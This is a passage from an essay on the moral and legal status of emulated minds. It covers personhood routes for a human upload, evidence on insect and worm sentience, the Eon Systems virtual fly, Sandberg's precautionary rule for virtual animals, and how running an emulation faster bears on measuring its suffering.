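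Company rights are also unlikely to lead to civil rights. O'Keefe (2018), in *On the (in)applicability of corporate rights cases to digital minds*, draws on a history of corporate rights by the law professor Adam Winkler, who found that American corporations won them mainly by asserting the rights of their members. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court protected political speech by corporations because it saw them as associations of citizens. In *NAACP v. Alabama*, a civil rights organisation relied on its members' First Amendment rights. A digital mind is not an association of people who already have rights, so these cases are a poor precedent. The upload could argue that he has one member, Martin, but he would not need a company if a court accepted that Martin still existed and had rights.

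The legal scholar Jessica Berg, whose theory Kalantry adopts, would allow a being to become a juristic person for its own sake, because it is conscious or can suffer. That is a better basis for an upload's rights than commercial convenience. However, Berg reserves natural personhood for biological humans who are born alive, and juristic persons' rights may not infringe on those of natural persons. A conscious upload would therefore have a lower legal status than a biological human with the same mind.

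Legislators could also grant rights one at a time. Leibo and colleagues point to two things that have some of the legal features of a person without being conscious. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, which is useful when its owners are abroad or hidden behind other companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, recognizing its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. An upload would need both the ship's liability and the river's entitlement to care, but legislators could introduce them at different times.

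This route might be open even in Utah, where Senator Michael Kennedy suggested during the hearings that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake rights of its own without making it a person. But the statute defines personhood as having a person's legal rights and obligations, and it doesn't specify how many of them an entity can have before it counts as a person.

Granting rights separately can be very slow. Mississippi began to let married women own property in 1839, but the Constitution did not protect women's right to vote until 1920. Still, it is probably the best way to begin, because a legislature can ban torturing uploads or copying them without consent without deciding whether the upload is Martin. Property rights and the right to sue could come next, since without them he would depend on Ruth or the company to enforce the ban. If the evidence that he is conscious became strong,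 stopping there would be hard to justify, and the legislature should make him a natural person.

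## Emulated worms and flies: do they count morally?

An uploaded man could at least tell a court that he was in pain. An emulated fly could not, and neither can a living one, so there are two separate things to doubt. Flies may feel nothing at all. Or flies may feel something, but an emulation may lack whatever makes them able to. If an emulation can be sentient only when the original animal is, the probabilities multiply:

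P(emulation is sentient) = P(animal is sentient) × P(emulation keeps what makes it sentient, given that the animal is)

If there is a one in five chance that flies are sentient, and an even chance that a faithful emulation would preserve their sentience, then the emulation has a one in ten chance of being sentient. A crude model with a one in a thousand chance of preserving sentience would have a one in 5,000 chance. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. It still helps to consider the two questions separately, because experiments on living animals can inform whether flies are sentient, while the details of the software can inform whether an emulation would preserve that sentience.

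### Feeling in insects

The classic case against insect pain is a 1984 review by the biologist Craig Eisemann and colleagues. They pointed out that insects keep walking on crushed feet without limping, and that a locust may go on eating while a mantis eats it. A mammal with such injuries would behave very differently.

Newer experiments are more favourable to insects. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between cool feeders and feeders heated to 55°C. The heated feeders always held strong sugar solution. The bees mostly avoided them when the cool feeders held equally strong solution, but used them more as the researchers weakened the solution in the cool feeders. A fixed reflex would have kept the bees away from the heat whatever the reward. The bees also relied partly on colours they had learned to associate with the feeders, which suggests that their brains were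 weighing the heat against the sugar.

In 2024 Gibbons and colleagues touched bees on one antenna with a hot probe, and the bees groomed that antenna more than the other. The extra grooming was brief, but Eisemann's review had treated the absence of such wound care as evidence against pain. Thang Khuong, Greg Neely and colleagues reported in 2019 that fruit flies, the insects that engineers are trying to emulate, became oversensitive to heat after losing a leg and remained so after the wound had healed. The injury had killed cells in the nerve cord that normally dampen signals of harmful heat.

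None of this proves that insects feel pain. Nervous systems can detect damage and respond to it without any experience, as when a person pulls their hand off a hot stove before they feel pain. Scientists also disagree about which parts of a brain sentience requires. *The edge of sentience in animals*, a blogger's summary of work by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, describes some positions that restrict sentience to animals with a primate's brain structures or a mammal's neocortex, which would exclude insects. In 2016, however, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued that in vertebrates the midbrain is enough for basic experience, because it combines information about the state of the body and the layout of its surroundings, and that the insect brain has structures that do the same job.

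The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Birch and two other philosophers launched in April 2024, takes a middle position. Its signatories see strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They consider it irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect an animal. The declaration is good evidence that many specialists take insect consciousness seriously, though not that they think it likely.

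Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, turns this position into a policy. He calls an animal a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it is sentient and is rich enough to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Adult insects qualify but larvae do not, so on this view an emulated adult fly would have a stronger claim to protection than an emulated maggot.

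The category "insects" may be too broad for judging emulations. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) note in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that recommendations about sentience usually rely on a few well-studied species, although lawmakers apply them to whole classes of animals. This may make sense for legislation, since simple laws are easier to follow, but an emulation copies one species. Much of the best evidence about insect sentience comes from bees, which have several times as many neurons as fruit flies.

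### Feeling in a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* can also trade off danger against food. In experiments that Dipon Ghosh, Michael Nitabach and colleagues published in 2016, worms had to cross a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which can dehydrate and kill them, to reach the smell of food. Hungry worms were more likely to cross than well-fed ones. The researchers traced much of this decision to signals between one type of interneuron and the sensory cells that detect the danger.

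If weighing a danger against a reward is a sign of sentience, this result is evidence that worms are sentient. But if a handful of cells can do the weighing, perhaps it doesn't require sentience, and the bees' behaviour is weaker evidence than it first seemed. The bees' case is somewhat stronger because they use learned colours. Barron and Klein also noticed that a hungry bee or ant returns to a place where it has found food before, whereas a hungry worm simply moves around more. They concluded that the worm probably has no point of view on its surroundings.

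The philosopher Kristin Andrews, another of the declaration's organisers, thinks that scientists should assume all animals are conscious and study how, and that the worm would be a good place to look. Assuming this may help research, but that is not a reason to think it true. Birch classes nematode worms as investigation priorities, meaning animals that fall short of being sentience candidates but might qualify after further research, and that people already affect in ways that would then call for precautions. This seems about right. Most of the doubt about an emulated worm is about whether real worms are sentient, whereas most of the doubt about an emulated fly is, at least for now, about the software.

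### What engineers have built

OpenWorm is an open science project to build a digital *C. elegans*. Its co-founder Stephen Larson told Harvard Political Review that the aim was a wriggling virtual worm that reproduced all 959 cells of the body, including the 302 neurons, but the project has not got that far. Its best-known offshoot is a Lego robot that ran a simple version of the worm's wiring and moved in a somewhat worm-like way. *The edge of sentience in AI* reports that learning about this robot made artificial sentience seem a real issue to Birch.

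The worm has been hard to emulate despite its small size, partly because a wiring map leaves out chemical signals. Fruit fly researchers have a much larger map and, for some behaviours, better results.

The main fly model comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. (*Drosophila* is the fruit fly.) They took a map of an adult fly's brain with about 50 million synapses, and modelled 127,400 of its neurons with the same two equations:

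dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is its input. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds, so without new input the neuron soon returns to rest. When another neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse between the two, or falls by the same amount for each inhibitory one. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets to −52. Shiu and colleagues took all the constants from earlier work except the 0.275, the only one they were free to adjust.

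They then switched on the neurons that taste sugar and watched which others fired. The activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis to feed. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the activity reached MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the real wiring. Switching on bitter taste neurons as well suppressed MN9, just as bitter food suppresses feeding in a living fly.

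The model also made a new prediction about Ir94e neurons, a little-known group of taste neurons that researchers had thought attracted flies to salt. It predicted that these neurons discourage feeding, though not enough to overcome a very strong taste of sugar. When the team used light to activate them in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often towards weak sugar water, but still did so for strong sugar water. In a separate test, on the circuit for cleaning the antennae, the model identified the same neurons as earlier experiments.

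Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of their model's predictions, and 91% were right. But for 106 of them, the team activated one type of cell at a time and recorded whether the proboscis moved, and only 14 types moved it. Always guessing "no" would have scored 87% on these tests. The model scored 95% and correctly identified ten of the 14. It was 84% accurate on the remaining predictions. These results are still impressive for such a simple model, but they concern a few feeding and cleaning circuits, not the behaviour of a whole fly.

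Eon Systems, the San Francisco startup where Philip Shiu now works, gave the model a body in March 2026. In the company's video, a virtual fly follows a taste trail towards banana slices, stops to wipe dust from its antennae, and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) calls the fly "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behaviour accuracy. The 91% figure seems to come from the 2024 paper, in which the model had no body.

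Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post from two days later, is much more careful. The brain model, now with about 140,000 neurons, exchanges signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain then set the body's speed and direction or start a behaviour such as grooming. A living fly has more than a thousand of these command neurons. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each of the few they used affects the body. Separate programs, trained by other researchers to imitate walking flies, move the legs. The virtual fly also has a model of the visual system, but Eon describes its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

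The post lists what is missing from the brain:

- the shapes of the neurons and the variety of their ion channels
- hunger, arousal and other internal states
- hormones and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond
- learning of any kind

The virtual fly does not meet the formal definition of an emulation, because the model's states do not match those of any fly's brain and its rule for moving from one state to the next is far simpler than a real brain's. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain preservation, called the video misleading. An Eon adviser who helped found the company calls the virtual fly a partial upload and compares the brain model's control over the body to a person's control over a video game character. "Partial" is fair if it refers to the wiring, which comes from a real brain.

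The lifelike movement adds very little evidence of a mind. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks, flies and steers by sight. It is controlled by a neural network that was trained on recordings of real flies and uses no map of a fly's brain.

### Could the virtual fly be in pain?

Nobody knows how to prove that a program feels nothing, but we can ask whether any part of Eon's emulated fly does what pain does in an animal. In a real fly, signals from an injured leg or a burnt abdomen enter through the nerve cord, which the brain map behind the model does not include. Eon's fly has taste, sight and touch on the antennae. Its body can therefore walk into a virtual flame without the brain receiving any signal that it is burning.

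Bitter taste is the closest thing the model has to an unpleasant sensation. Bitter neurons inhibit the cells just upstream of the feeding muscles, so the proboscis stays in. A short chain of cells could stop a movement this way without anything feeling disgusted. The model also balances attractive tastes against aversive ones, since strong sugar overcomes the Ir94e signal. This is roughly the pattern in the bumblebee experiment, but here it comes from two equations and a table of connections. The better conclusion is that this kind of trade-off is weak evidence of feeling, not that the program feels.

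Pain also has lasting effects on animals, making them guard an injury, avoid the place where it happened, and lose interest in food. In flies, neurons that release dopamine help mark an experience as bad so that the fly learns from it. The model has no learning and no neuromodulators, so its dopamine neurons cannot do this. The lasting sensitivity that Khuong and colleagues found could not occur either, because nothing in the program changes after an injury.

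The 2024 model is also almost entirely silent. A living brain is always active, but every neuron in the model has a resting firing rate of zero. In the strongest sugar test, 455 of the 127,400 neurons fired. The model's neurons affect each other only by firing, so the team could have deleted the rest without changing the result.

People who disagree about faithful emulations can therefore largely agree about this one. Functionalists would say that it lacks most of pain's causal role. It also lacks the living tissue, or the right kind of chip, that others think consciousness needs. The exception would be someone who holds that any signal that inhibits an action is a little painful, but that view also implies that very simple programs nobody worries about feel pain.

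Andregg says that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, and that Eon takes the possibility seriously and is working to give it "a rich environment, not just a test box". This attitude is right but premature for this fly, which cannot get bored because it has no memory of the last minute. It will matter more for later versions. Eon plans to scan a body along with a brain, and its post lists learning and better models of the nerve cord as likely next steps. Researchers' larger map of a male fly already includes the nerve cord. Each of these additions would make the model more useful, but would also remove a reason to think it feels nothing.

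### Sandberg's rule

Sandberg proposed in 2014 that people should judge the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. His rule, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is that modellers should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. In the formula above, this means acting as if the emulation keeps whatever makes the animal sentient, so that the only remaining doubt is whether the animal itself is sentient.

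Sandberg's main reason for protecting emulated animals is that nobody can settle whether they suffer, and neglecting one that does is much worse than protecting one that doesn't. He told Live Science that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and that there is no easy way to prove it. Needless protection wastes some effort, but neglect may amount to torturing an animal. This is a good argument as long as protection takes little effort, and with emulations it often does.

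He also argues that whoever pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one. This argument, which resembles Kant's view that cruelty to animals makes people cruel, is less convincing. A researcher testing a painkiller may have no cruel impulse, and millions of people shoot simulated soldiers without becoming murderers. The argument also gives no reason to protect the mouse for its own sake.

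A more practical reason is Sandberg's warning that once a laboratory decides something doesn't matter morally, its scientists have a motive to keep believing that, since changing their minds would mean more work and an uncomfortable look at what they had already done. There is plenty of evidence for this in farming and animal research. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* adds that dealing with emulated animals would give people practice for emulated humans, where mistakes would be more serious.

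The rule has an exception for contrary evidence. Sandberg told Ars Technica that if an emulation's electrical activity did not look like the real animal's, that would suggest the simulation was not close at all. If the activity looked like an epileptic seizure, he said, the emulation was probably not conscious, but it would be close enough to be worrying. The exception makes the rule much more reasonable. It also excludes the Eon fly, at least for now, because nearly all of the emulation's neurons are silent, which looks nothing like the activity in a real fly's brain.

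### Objections to the rule

One objection is that the rule will protect a great deal of software that isn't sentient. That is true if computational functionalism is false, and nobody would ever find out. The strength of the objection depends on what the rule requires. Leaving out some pain signals would be a small burden on a laboratory, but giving each of a million emulated mice a claim on public money would be expensive. Precautions should therefore be less demanding when sentience is less likely. In Birch's framework, precautions must be proportionate to the risk, and citizens' assemblies would help decide what is proportionate.

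More seriously, the rule could prolong experiments on living animals. Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter* explains that virtual research is attractive because scientists could control each test precisely and study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. If the law treated an emulated mouse exactly like a living one, laboratories would have less reason to switch. But living mice are almost certainly sentient and emulated mice may not be, so replacing a living mouse with one emulated mouse reduces expected suffering if the test is equally painful. A good version of the rule would govern how researchers treat an emulation but still let them choose it over a living animal.

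The preference has a limit, because researchers might not replace animals one for one. If an emulated mouse has a one in ten chance of being sentient, a test that once used 20 living mice and now uses 1,000 emulated ones has the expected suffering of 100 mice. The same article warns that suffering virtual animals could easily outnumber the living ones in a laboratory. Building the emulations also takes living animals, which should be counted too. Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* reports Sandberg's prediction that researchers will start with animals such as pond snails and fruit flies and then move on to mice.

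The most difficult objection in practice is that the rule has no clear threshold. It is stated for an emulated system and its original, but existing programs are partial and will become less so by small steps. A model of the feeding circuit is plainly not a fly, but one with every neuron, every modulator, learning and a body plausibly counts as one under the rule. A team would have to start taking precautions somewhere between the two, and Sandberg does not say where. Some simulations do not copy any original. One that worries him is CyberChild, a simulated infant by the scientist Rodney Cotterill, which had only about 21 neurons in each brain region but many regions connected as in a real brain.

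A team could keep a list of features that plausibly matter to feeling, such as pathways for detecting injury, neuromodulators, lasting internal states and learning from punishment, and add precautions as the model acquires them. This is probably better than looking for a sharp threshold. It would require judgement, and teams would disagree about borderline cases, but ethics committees already make similar judgements about how severe an experiment is.

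The rule may also provide too little protection. Ars Technica points out that even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on what researchers do to invertebrates. If people may boil, crush or starve fruit flies at will, treating an emulated fly like a living one gives it no protection. The rule makes more sense if it means treating an emulated fly as a living fly should be treated, which may be better than how living flies are treated now. A damaged emulation could also be worse off than any living animal, in which case equal treatment would not be enough. Sandberg himself raises the possibility that software could experience something worse than suffering.

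### What the rule would mean in a laboratory

Painkillers are the simplest precaution. Sandberg suggests that modellers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain, which might work far better than any drug. In a model like Shiu's, an engineer can silence a neuron by setting its output to zero, without the side effects a drug can have on the liver or heart. But nobody knows which signals to remove in a fly, beyond those from the sensory cells that detect damage, and a team studying pain or a new painkiller needs those signals. Sentience also includes more than pain, as Birch stresses, so an animal without pain might still be frightened or hungry.

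Painful tests therefore need limits as well. *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (Sandberg 2015) suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation. *The Interests of Digital Minds* proposes something like the three Rs of animal research: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures to cause less suffering. It also cautions that digital minds may differ too much from animals for the old guidelines to fit well, and that many of the questions lack agreed criteria.

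Some of the differences make the three Rs easier to follow. A team studying feeding could replace the emulated fly with the feeding circuit alone. It could reduce the number of runs by saving complete records and sharing them, because a program that starts from the same state, with the same inputs and random numbers, will do the same thing every time. Repeating a painful run would add suffering, if there is any, without adding knowledge. The team could refine a test by having the program stop automatically when activity in the pain pathways passed a set level.

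The animals' surroundings matter too. Gizmodo reports that virtual environments may be too boring for emulated animals, in which case programmers would have to enrich them. Laboratories already give living mice nesting material and tunnels for the same reason. A programmer could also easily starve an emulation that gets hungry by forgetting to put food in its environment.

Storage and deletion need a separate policy. An emulated fly feels nothing while stored, so pausing it does no harm at the time. Deletion is harder to judge. If death is bad because it takes away a good future, deleting a fly that would have had a pleasant life is a loss, though probably a small one, since flies seem to have few plans or attachments. BioEdge raises the question of whether an emulated animal is really dead if identical copies of the software remain. It is hard to see what a fly would lose if one of those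 copies were deleted.

A sensible policy would treat suffering as the main danger and death as a lesser one. Technicians would stop any run that showed signs of distress or a seizure, even if the animal never ran again, just as vets put down laboratory animals whose suffering they cannot relieve. Stopping an emulated human without consent would be much harder to justify. No run would continue unattended after an experiment ended. The laboratory would keep one stored copy of each animal where storage was cheap. It would also log every run so that an inspector could see how many animals had been run and what had happened to them.

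### Who could sue for a fly?

Chomanski asks whether it is permissible to create emulated animals at all, and answers with another thought experiment about a genie. All the stray kittens and puppies in a city will die before they can feel anything, unless people accept the genie's offer to give them to families as pets. Accepting would obviously be fine if everyone acted justly, and obviously wrong if people enjoyed cruelty. In the real world, it depends on whether institutions would protect the animals well, and Chomanski doubts that existing ones would.

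The US Animal Welfare Act would be the obvious law to extend to emulated animals. But it excludes farm animals, as well as the rats and mice that make up most laboratory mammals. If lawmakers exclude living mice because protecting them would be inconvenient, they may well exclude emulated ones. Some scholars say that officials enforce the Act too weakly, and one argues that it harms animals on balance. It applies only to warm-blooded animals, so it does not protect flies or worms. Neither does British law on animal experiments, which covers only vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses.

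Review boards have a similar gap. In the United States, the committees that oversee animal research deal mainly with vertebrates, and a team that works only with software has no animals to report. Chomanski complains that nobody has a good measure of whether such boards work. Measuring this would be harder for emulations, because even the board members would not know whether the subjects could suffer. Sloat quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who expects the first conscious machines to have serious deficits and no representatives on any ethics committee.

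The competing protection agencies that Chomanski favours for emulated humans could not protect an emulated fly either, because a fly cannot choose an agency or sign a contract. That leaves his proposal to let other people sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages. American law already allows something similar for fraud against the government, where a private person can sue in the government's name and usually keeps 15–30% of the money recovered. In a 2004 case about whales and dolphins, a federal appeals court said that the Constitution does not stop Congress from letting animals sue, although Congress had not done so. Animals could be allowed to sue without becoming legal persons in any wider sense.

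The main difficulty with such lawsuits is that a plaintiff seeking damages for cruelty to an emulated fly would presumably have to prove that it suffered, which nobody can do. The law could avoid this problem by penalising breaches of a written standard instead. A plaintiff would then have to prove only that the laboratory had kept no log, or had left out a required painkiller.

Birch's proposals could supply the standard. He would require a licence for any company whose work creates even a small risk of producing an artificial sentience candidate, whether or not it intends to. To get the licence, the company would have to sign a code of good practice that includes being open about its work, and help pay for writing the code if none existed. He also thinks regulation should anticipate how the technology could credibly develop. On that view, a code for emulated flies should be written while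 the flies are still as crude as Eon's.

Investigators who profit from abuse would be more tempted to let it continue when the victims are emulated animals rather than emulated humans, because the animals couldn't complain about the delay. Chomanski suggests that companies might sell liability insurance to the makers of emulations, to limit this temptation and protect makers from opportunistic suits. Insurers would want fewer claims, so they would have reason to inspect laboratories and charge careless ones more. Insurance would work only if penalties were large enough for laboratories to want it, and a court that saw the victim as just a fly might set them very low.

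## Running a mind faster: clock time and subjective time

A laboratory's log might show that an emulated mouse was in pain for 3.6 seconds. If the emulation was running a thousand times faster than a living brain, it went through an hour's worth of brain activity in that time. An inspector trying to limit suffering would need to know whether to count the 3.6 seconds or the hour.

### The speedup factor

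The speedup factor, k, is the number of seconds of a brain's normal activity that an emulation gets through in one second of clock time. On the simplest view of how much time the emulation lives through,

subjective time = k × clock time.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed who watches through a camera as somebody drops a coffee mug. One second of the fall lasts about 17 minutes for her, so she can finish the morning paper and send a few emails before the mug lands. At 1,000,000 times normal speed, she would live through a year every 31 seconds and a thousand years in under nine hours. Bostrom and Shulman accept that subjective time scales with speed in this way. They hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience.

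The factor k compares an emulation's speed only with that of its own original. An emulated fly running at its natural pace has k = 1, even if flies experience more subjective time per second than people do.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also propose a principle of subjective rate of time, though they do not argue for it. When the duration of an experience matters for its own sake, they suggest, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". Their example is an upload given a four-year prison sentence. At k = 1,000, four years of clock time would be 4,000 years for her, while four years of her subjective time would take about a day and a half of clock time. Hardly anyone would think 4,000 years in a cell was fair. But a prisoner loses thoughts, plans and conversations as well as comfort, so the example doesn't settle how to measure a pain.

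A more direct argument for the principle comes from comparing two runs of the same program. The rule that takes an emulation from one state to the next does not depend on clock time. Suppose a team runs an upload through a day in a virtual village, then restarts her from the same saved state on a machine twice as fast, with the village sped up to match. Every input arrives at the same step, so she goes through the same states. She has the same headache from two until three, village time, and in the evening she describes the same day. It would be strange if the headache were only half as bad the second time, when nothing she could notice is different. Her description adds little to the argument, though, because the program would produce it at any speed.

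### How fast could a mind run?

An emulation works out each state from the one before. Extra processors can share the work within a step, but they can't start the next step early, so the time needed to compute each step limits the speedup factor k. Suppose each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time.

| k | Steps per second | Time for each step | Distance light travels in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
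| 1 | 10 thousand | 0.1 milliseconds | 30 kilometres |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 100 nanoseconds | 30 metres |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 centimetres |

A processor with five billion clock cycles a second would have 500 cycles for each step at a speedup of k = 1,000, but only half a cycle at k = 1,000,000. A millionfold speedup would therefore need a different kind of hardware, perhaps circuits that act directly as neurons.

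Distance also limits how fast an emulation can run. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, one two-millionth of the speed of light. To run a million times faster, a brain-sized machine would have to send some signals at half the speed of light. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think this should be physically possible, but a machine that filled a large hall could not run that fast. A fast nerve signal crosses 15 centimetres of brain in a millisecond, and light takes a third of a microsecond to cross a 100-metre hall. That would limit k to about 3,000, unless engineers kept strongly connected regions close together.

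Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, with each further increase costing more as speeds approach the limits of technology. Large brain simulations have mostly run slower than real brains. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that an IBM simulation of 1.6 billion neurons of cat visual cortex, on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors, ran about 643 times slower than real time for each hertz of average firing rate. At one hertz, k was about 0.0016. Smaller models can run much faster. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) describes a full-scale model of a local circuit of cortex that ran faster than real time on a single conventional machine. An emulated worm or fly would probably be the first to run very fast, because it would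 need far less computation per step than an emulated human.

The factor can also vary within a run. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) distinguishes keeping pace on average from keeping pace at every step, which is harder because bursts of firing take longer to process. A robot steered by an emulation might fall over during a burst. A virtual world could be paused until the emulation caught up, and the emulation would not notice.

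### Judged time, felt time and processing

Judged duration is how long someone believes an experience lasted. Felt duration is how quickly or slowly time seems to pass during it. The amount of processing is how much brain activity, real or emulated, occurs during the experience, and k measures the rate of this activity.

Judged duration is the easiest to set aside. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen 2025) gives the example of a woman who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five. Her mistake does not make her any better off. Judged and felt duration also vary independently in experiments. For sounds of up to about half a minute, people's reports of how fast time was passing were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sounds lasted.

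Felt duration is harder to define, especially for an emulation. If an upload's virtual village speeds up along with her, nothing in it seems slow to her. Mogensen points out that time probably seems to pass neither quickly nor slowly for any mind perceiving the world in its normal way. He therefore looks for the feature that changes in a person when time seems to drag, and asks whether the normal level of that feature differs between kinds of mind.

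Processing does not depend on how time seems to anyone. In *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik (2011) agrees with another contributor to an online discussion that if a computation that produces happiness takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally however fast a machine runs them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky seem to mean something similar. They say a stimulant drug can make more time seem to have passed without much changing the speed of the brain's basic computations, and they do not count this as a change in subjective time. So arguing that felt duration is unimportant does not automatically refute their principle.

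### Do some animals live faster than we do?

People cannot yet talk to a fast emulation, but they can study animals that may experience time faster than humans do. In a July 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the philosopher Jason Schukraft estimated a 70% chance that species differ in their subjective experience of time in ways that matter morally. By this he meant that some animals spend at least half their waking lives experiencing things at least twice as fast as some others. He concluded from thirteen measures of nervous systems, reactions and senses that the fastest species experience time at most a hundred times as fast as the slowest, with humans near the middle. He thought songbirds and honeybees might have two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as people.

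Some of the evidence comes from reaction times. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times faster than the largest. Some flies startle within five milliseconds, whereas a person takes at least 30 milliseconds to blink at a puff of air. But small muscles move faster than large ones, and a reflex may involve no experience.

Flicker fusion is a more direct test of perception. Researchers make a light flicker faster until the animal can't distinguish it from a steady one. Mogensen gives a threshold of about 60 flashes a second for humans, 146 for a small bird called the pied flycatcher, and 200–350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. On a naive reading, a fly experiences three to six seconds for every second a human does.

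An animal's flicker-fusion threshold measures how finely its visual system divides time, which may differ from the speed of its other senses or its thinking. Even if all of these were equally fast, finer division would not show that a second feels longer to the animal. A film with 120 frames a second shows movement more smoothly than one with 24, but it doesn't last longer. In people, time also seems able to feel slower without vision dividing it more finely. Frightened people often report that time slowed down, but a 2007 experiment on people in free fall found no improvement in how finely they could see events in time. A high threshold also doesn't show that a fly experiences anything, since an unconscious camera can detect fast flicker too.

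A sped-up emulation is a simpler case because its senses, thoughts and reactions all speed up by the same factor. We don't have to infer how fast it thinks and reacts from how fast it sees.

### Why felt duration may not matter

Mogensen challenges the claim that, if two pains are equally intense and last equally long in clock time, the one that feels longer is worse. He takes the most plausible theories of what felt duration is and asks whether felt duration, as each theory describes it, matters in itself.

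According to the speed-of-thought theory, time seems to slow down when a person's conscious thoughts speed up relative to outside events. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Most people in a study of such emergencies also reported faster thoughts, which would help someone escape.

Even if this theory is true, Mogensen finds it obvious that a burn is no worse merely because the victim's thoughts and memories are moving faster relative to the outside world. Faster thoughts may lead her to dwell on the burn or dread what comes next, which can make it hurt more, but that changes the pain's intensity rather than its duration. He adds that it may be impossible to compare amounts of thought between very different minds, just as we can't compare the amount of charge flowing through a wire with the amount of water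 flowing through a pipe.

The theory implies that an upload's headache would become less bad if she turned from watching the real world to watching a virtual village running at her own speed, which is hard to believe. At k = 1,000, she thinks much faster than events unfold in the real world, but not faster than they unfold in the village. This supports Mogensen's conclusion about felt duration, but it is no objection to counting processing, which stays the same whichever world she watches.

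The other theory, about perception, holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. Some experiments suggest that frames exist. In one from 2020, people watched a stream of vertical lines, some of which had small sideways offsets. Two opposite offsets cancelled out if they came within about 450 milliseconds of each other. But when offsets came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. We would expect this if the brain collects information for a fixed period and then starts again.

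Mogensen questions whether more frames of pain are simply more pain, because a mind with continuous experience and no frames seems possible. If we count all of its experience as a single frame, eight hours of agony would be no worse for it than one second. If we count infinitely many frames, any pain it had would outweigh all the pain of minds like ours. So we need a reason why dividing a pain into frames should make it worse, and Mogensen considers two.

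More frames could make a pain worse by preserving peaks that fewer frames would average out. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity, and a pain's intensity alternates between 2 and 8. If a mind feels both levels, the pain's average badness is (4 + 64) ÷ 2 = 34, but if it feels only the average intensity of 5, the badness is 25. This argument works only if badness rises faster than intensity and slower minds average their pains. It also gives no reason to think more frames make a steady pain worse.

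The other reason is that there may be brief gaps without experience between frames. If each burst of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, then fitting in more bursts could fill the gaps with pain. But once the gaps are full, the pain can't increase further, so it can grow at most by a factor of

1 + y/x.

With bursts of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 30, extra frames could make the pain at most four times as bad. For a pain to become a million times worse in this way, experience would have to fill only a millionth of our waking lives. Mogensen also points out that this explanation still measures pain by clock time, since the pain gets worse only by filling more of it. The explanation would not apply to a uniformly sped-up emulation, because the bursts would shrink along with the gaps and pain would fill the same fraction of each second.

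Mogensen admits that a better theory might show why felt duration matters, and describes his argument as a challenge to find one. In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, his summary of an earlier version of the paper, he gives a 10–30% chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in ways that matter morally. His figure is lower than Schukraft's mainly because he doubts that such differences matter, rather than that they exist.

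Schukraft argues by analogy that when two animals receive the same electric shock, what matters is how much it hurts each of them, not the voltage, and that duration should likewise depend on the subject. Mogensen replies that we can already distinguish how long a hand touches a hot stove from how long the burning feeling lasts. He agrees that the length of the feeling is what matters, but says a clock can measure it. This is a fair reply to the analogy, though it leaves open whether clock time is the right measure when the whole brain speeds up.

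### The copies of Simone

Many people find the case of digital copies more persuasive than any theory of felt duration. In Mogensen's version, a woman called Simone has tiny probes throughout her nervous system from birth that record everything her neurons do. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. If the simulations are conscious, each life feels the same from the inside, with the same joys and pains. It seems to follow that the good and bad feelings in each life add up to the same total, so clock time cannot be the right measure.

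Mogensen accepts that if the totals are equal, felt duration is a plausible explanation. But he denies that we have good reason to think they are equal, and he responds to two arguments that they are.

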